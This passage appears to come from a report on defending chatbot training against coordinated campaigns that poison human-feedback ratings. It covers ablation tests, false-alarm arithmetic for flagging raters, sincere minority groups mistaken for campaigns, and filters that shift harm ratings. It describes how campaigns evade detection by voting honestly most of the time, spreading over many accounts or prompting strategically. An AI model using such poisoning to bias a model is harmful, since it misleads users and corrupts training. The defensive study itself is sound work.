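A developer without rater IDs can still test a batch of feedback by training one candidate model with it and another without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their responses to the same prompts. Changing only the batch avoids a problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which combined several changes, so the effect of each was uncertain.

Small changes take many answers to detect. If a batch of ratings raises the share of answers that mention a brand from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 answers from each model for an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. A developer who tests 1,000 behaviours this way should expect about 50 false alarms. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm across all 1,000 tests to 5% raises the requirement to about 7,100 answers per model. This is practical if software can check the answers,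 as it can for brand names.

Two training runs on the same data can also produce slightly different models, so the developer should compare the change with the differences between models trained on ordinary batches.

Choosing the test prompts is harder. In the feedback-button attack described earlier, the poisoning barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge. A campaign that concentrates its votes will make some topics unusually common in the batch, so a developer could write extra test prompts on those topics, then use influence scores or retraining to trace any change to particular votes.

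### Why most flagged raters may be innocent

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when campaign members are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a million raters, or 0.5%, belong to a campaign. A test that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest raters will flag 4,750 campaign members and 9,950 honest raters. The table compares this test with a stricter one and with flagging only raters flagged by two independent tests.

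| Rule | Campaign members flagged | Honest raters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% false alarms | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| One test, 0.1% false alarms | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| Two tests, 1% false alarms each | 4,513 | 100 | 98% |

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. Banning everyone who fails the first test would punish two honest people for each campaign member. But leaving their votes out of training would cut the campaign's share of raters from 0.5% to about 0.03%, while losing only 1% of the honest raters. A developer can reasonably discount votes on evidence far too weak to justify closing an account.

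The last row of the table is realistic only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. Two tests that both measure unusual votes would often flag the same honest people. Combining a test of voting patterns with account checks should work better, because an honest person with rare opinions is no more likely than anyone else to share a phone number with 20 other accounts.

Removing 1% of honest raters is also harmless only if the removed raters resemble the rest. If all 9,950 removed raters came from a community that makes up 2% of raters, the filter would remove half of that community.

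### Sincere voters who look like a campaign

This risk is greatest for groups whose members agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. The dialect speakers in the earlier example might also rate the same answers and arrive together after someone shares a link, so a search for shared targets, timing and agreement would flag them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes careless and malicious votes from votes that reflect personal taste on questions with no single right answer. An unusual vote on such a question is poor evidence of bad faith.

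Detection methods can also miss real campaigns. Members who vote honestly most of the time leave weaker evidence in their individual records, and a campaign spread over many accounts leaves less evidence in each. Strategic prompting may involve no false votes, in which case a test for dishonesty won't detect it, but a developer can still reduce the weight of prompts that have become too common.

Filters that seem neutral can also change what a model learns about right and wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues studied people who rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart. The typical annotator was inconsistent on more than a third of the pairs of similar prompts. One scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

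Removing the least consistent annotators, which looks like ordinary quality control, flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, as described earlier. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, so the filter favoured a stricter view of harm. Demographic and political traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so checking the remaining raters' backgrounds would probably not have revealed the shift.

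The stricter ratings may be better, since people who answer consistently may have thought harder about the question. But extreme answers also score well on the measure, because someone who gives every prompt a score of 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

A filter against campaigns could have similar effects. Before adopting one, a developer can train with and without the flagged raters and see which judgements change. If the only difference is that the model stops praising one brand, the decision is easy. If the model's view of what counts as harmful changes, the developer is choosing whose values the model will follow, and should do so openly instead of treating it as data cleaning.
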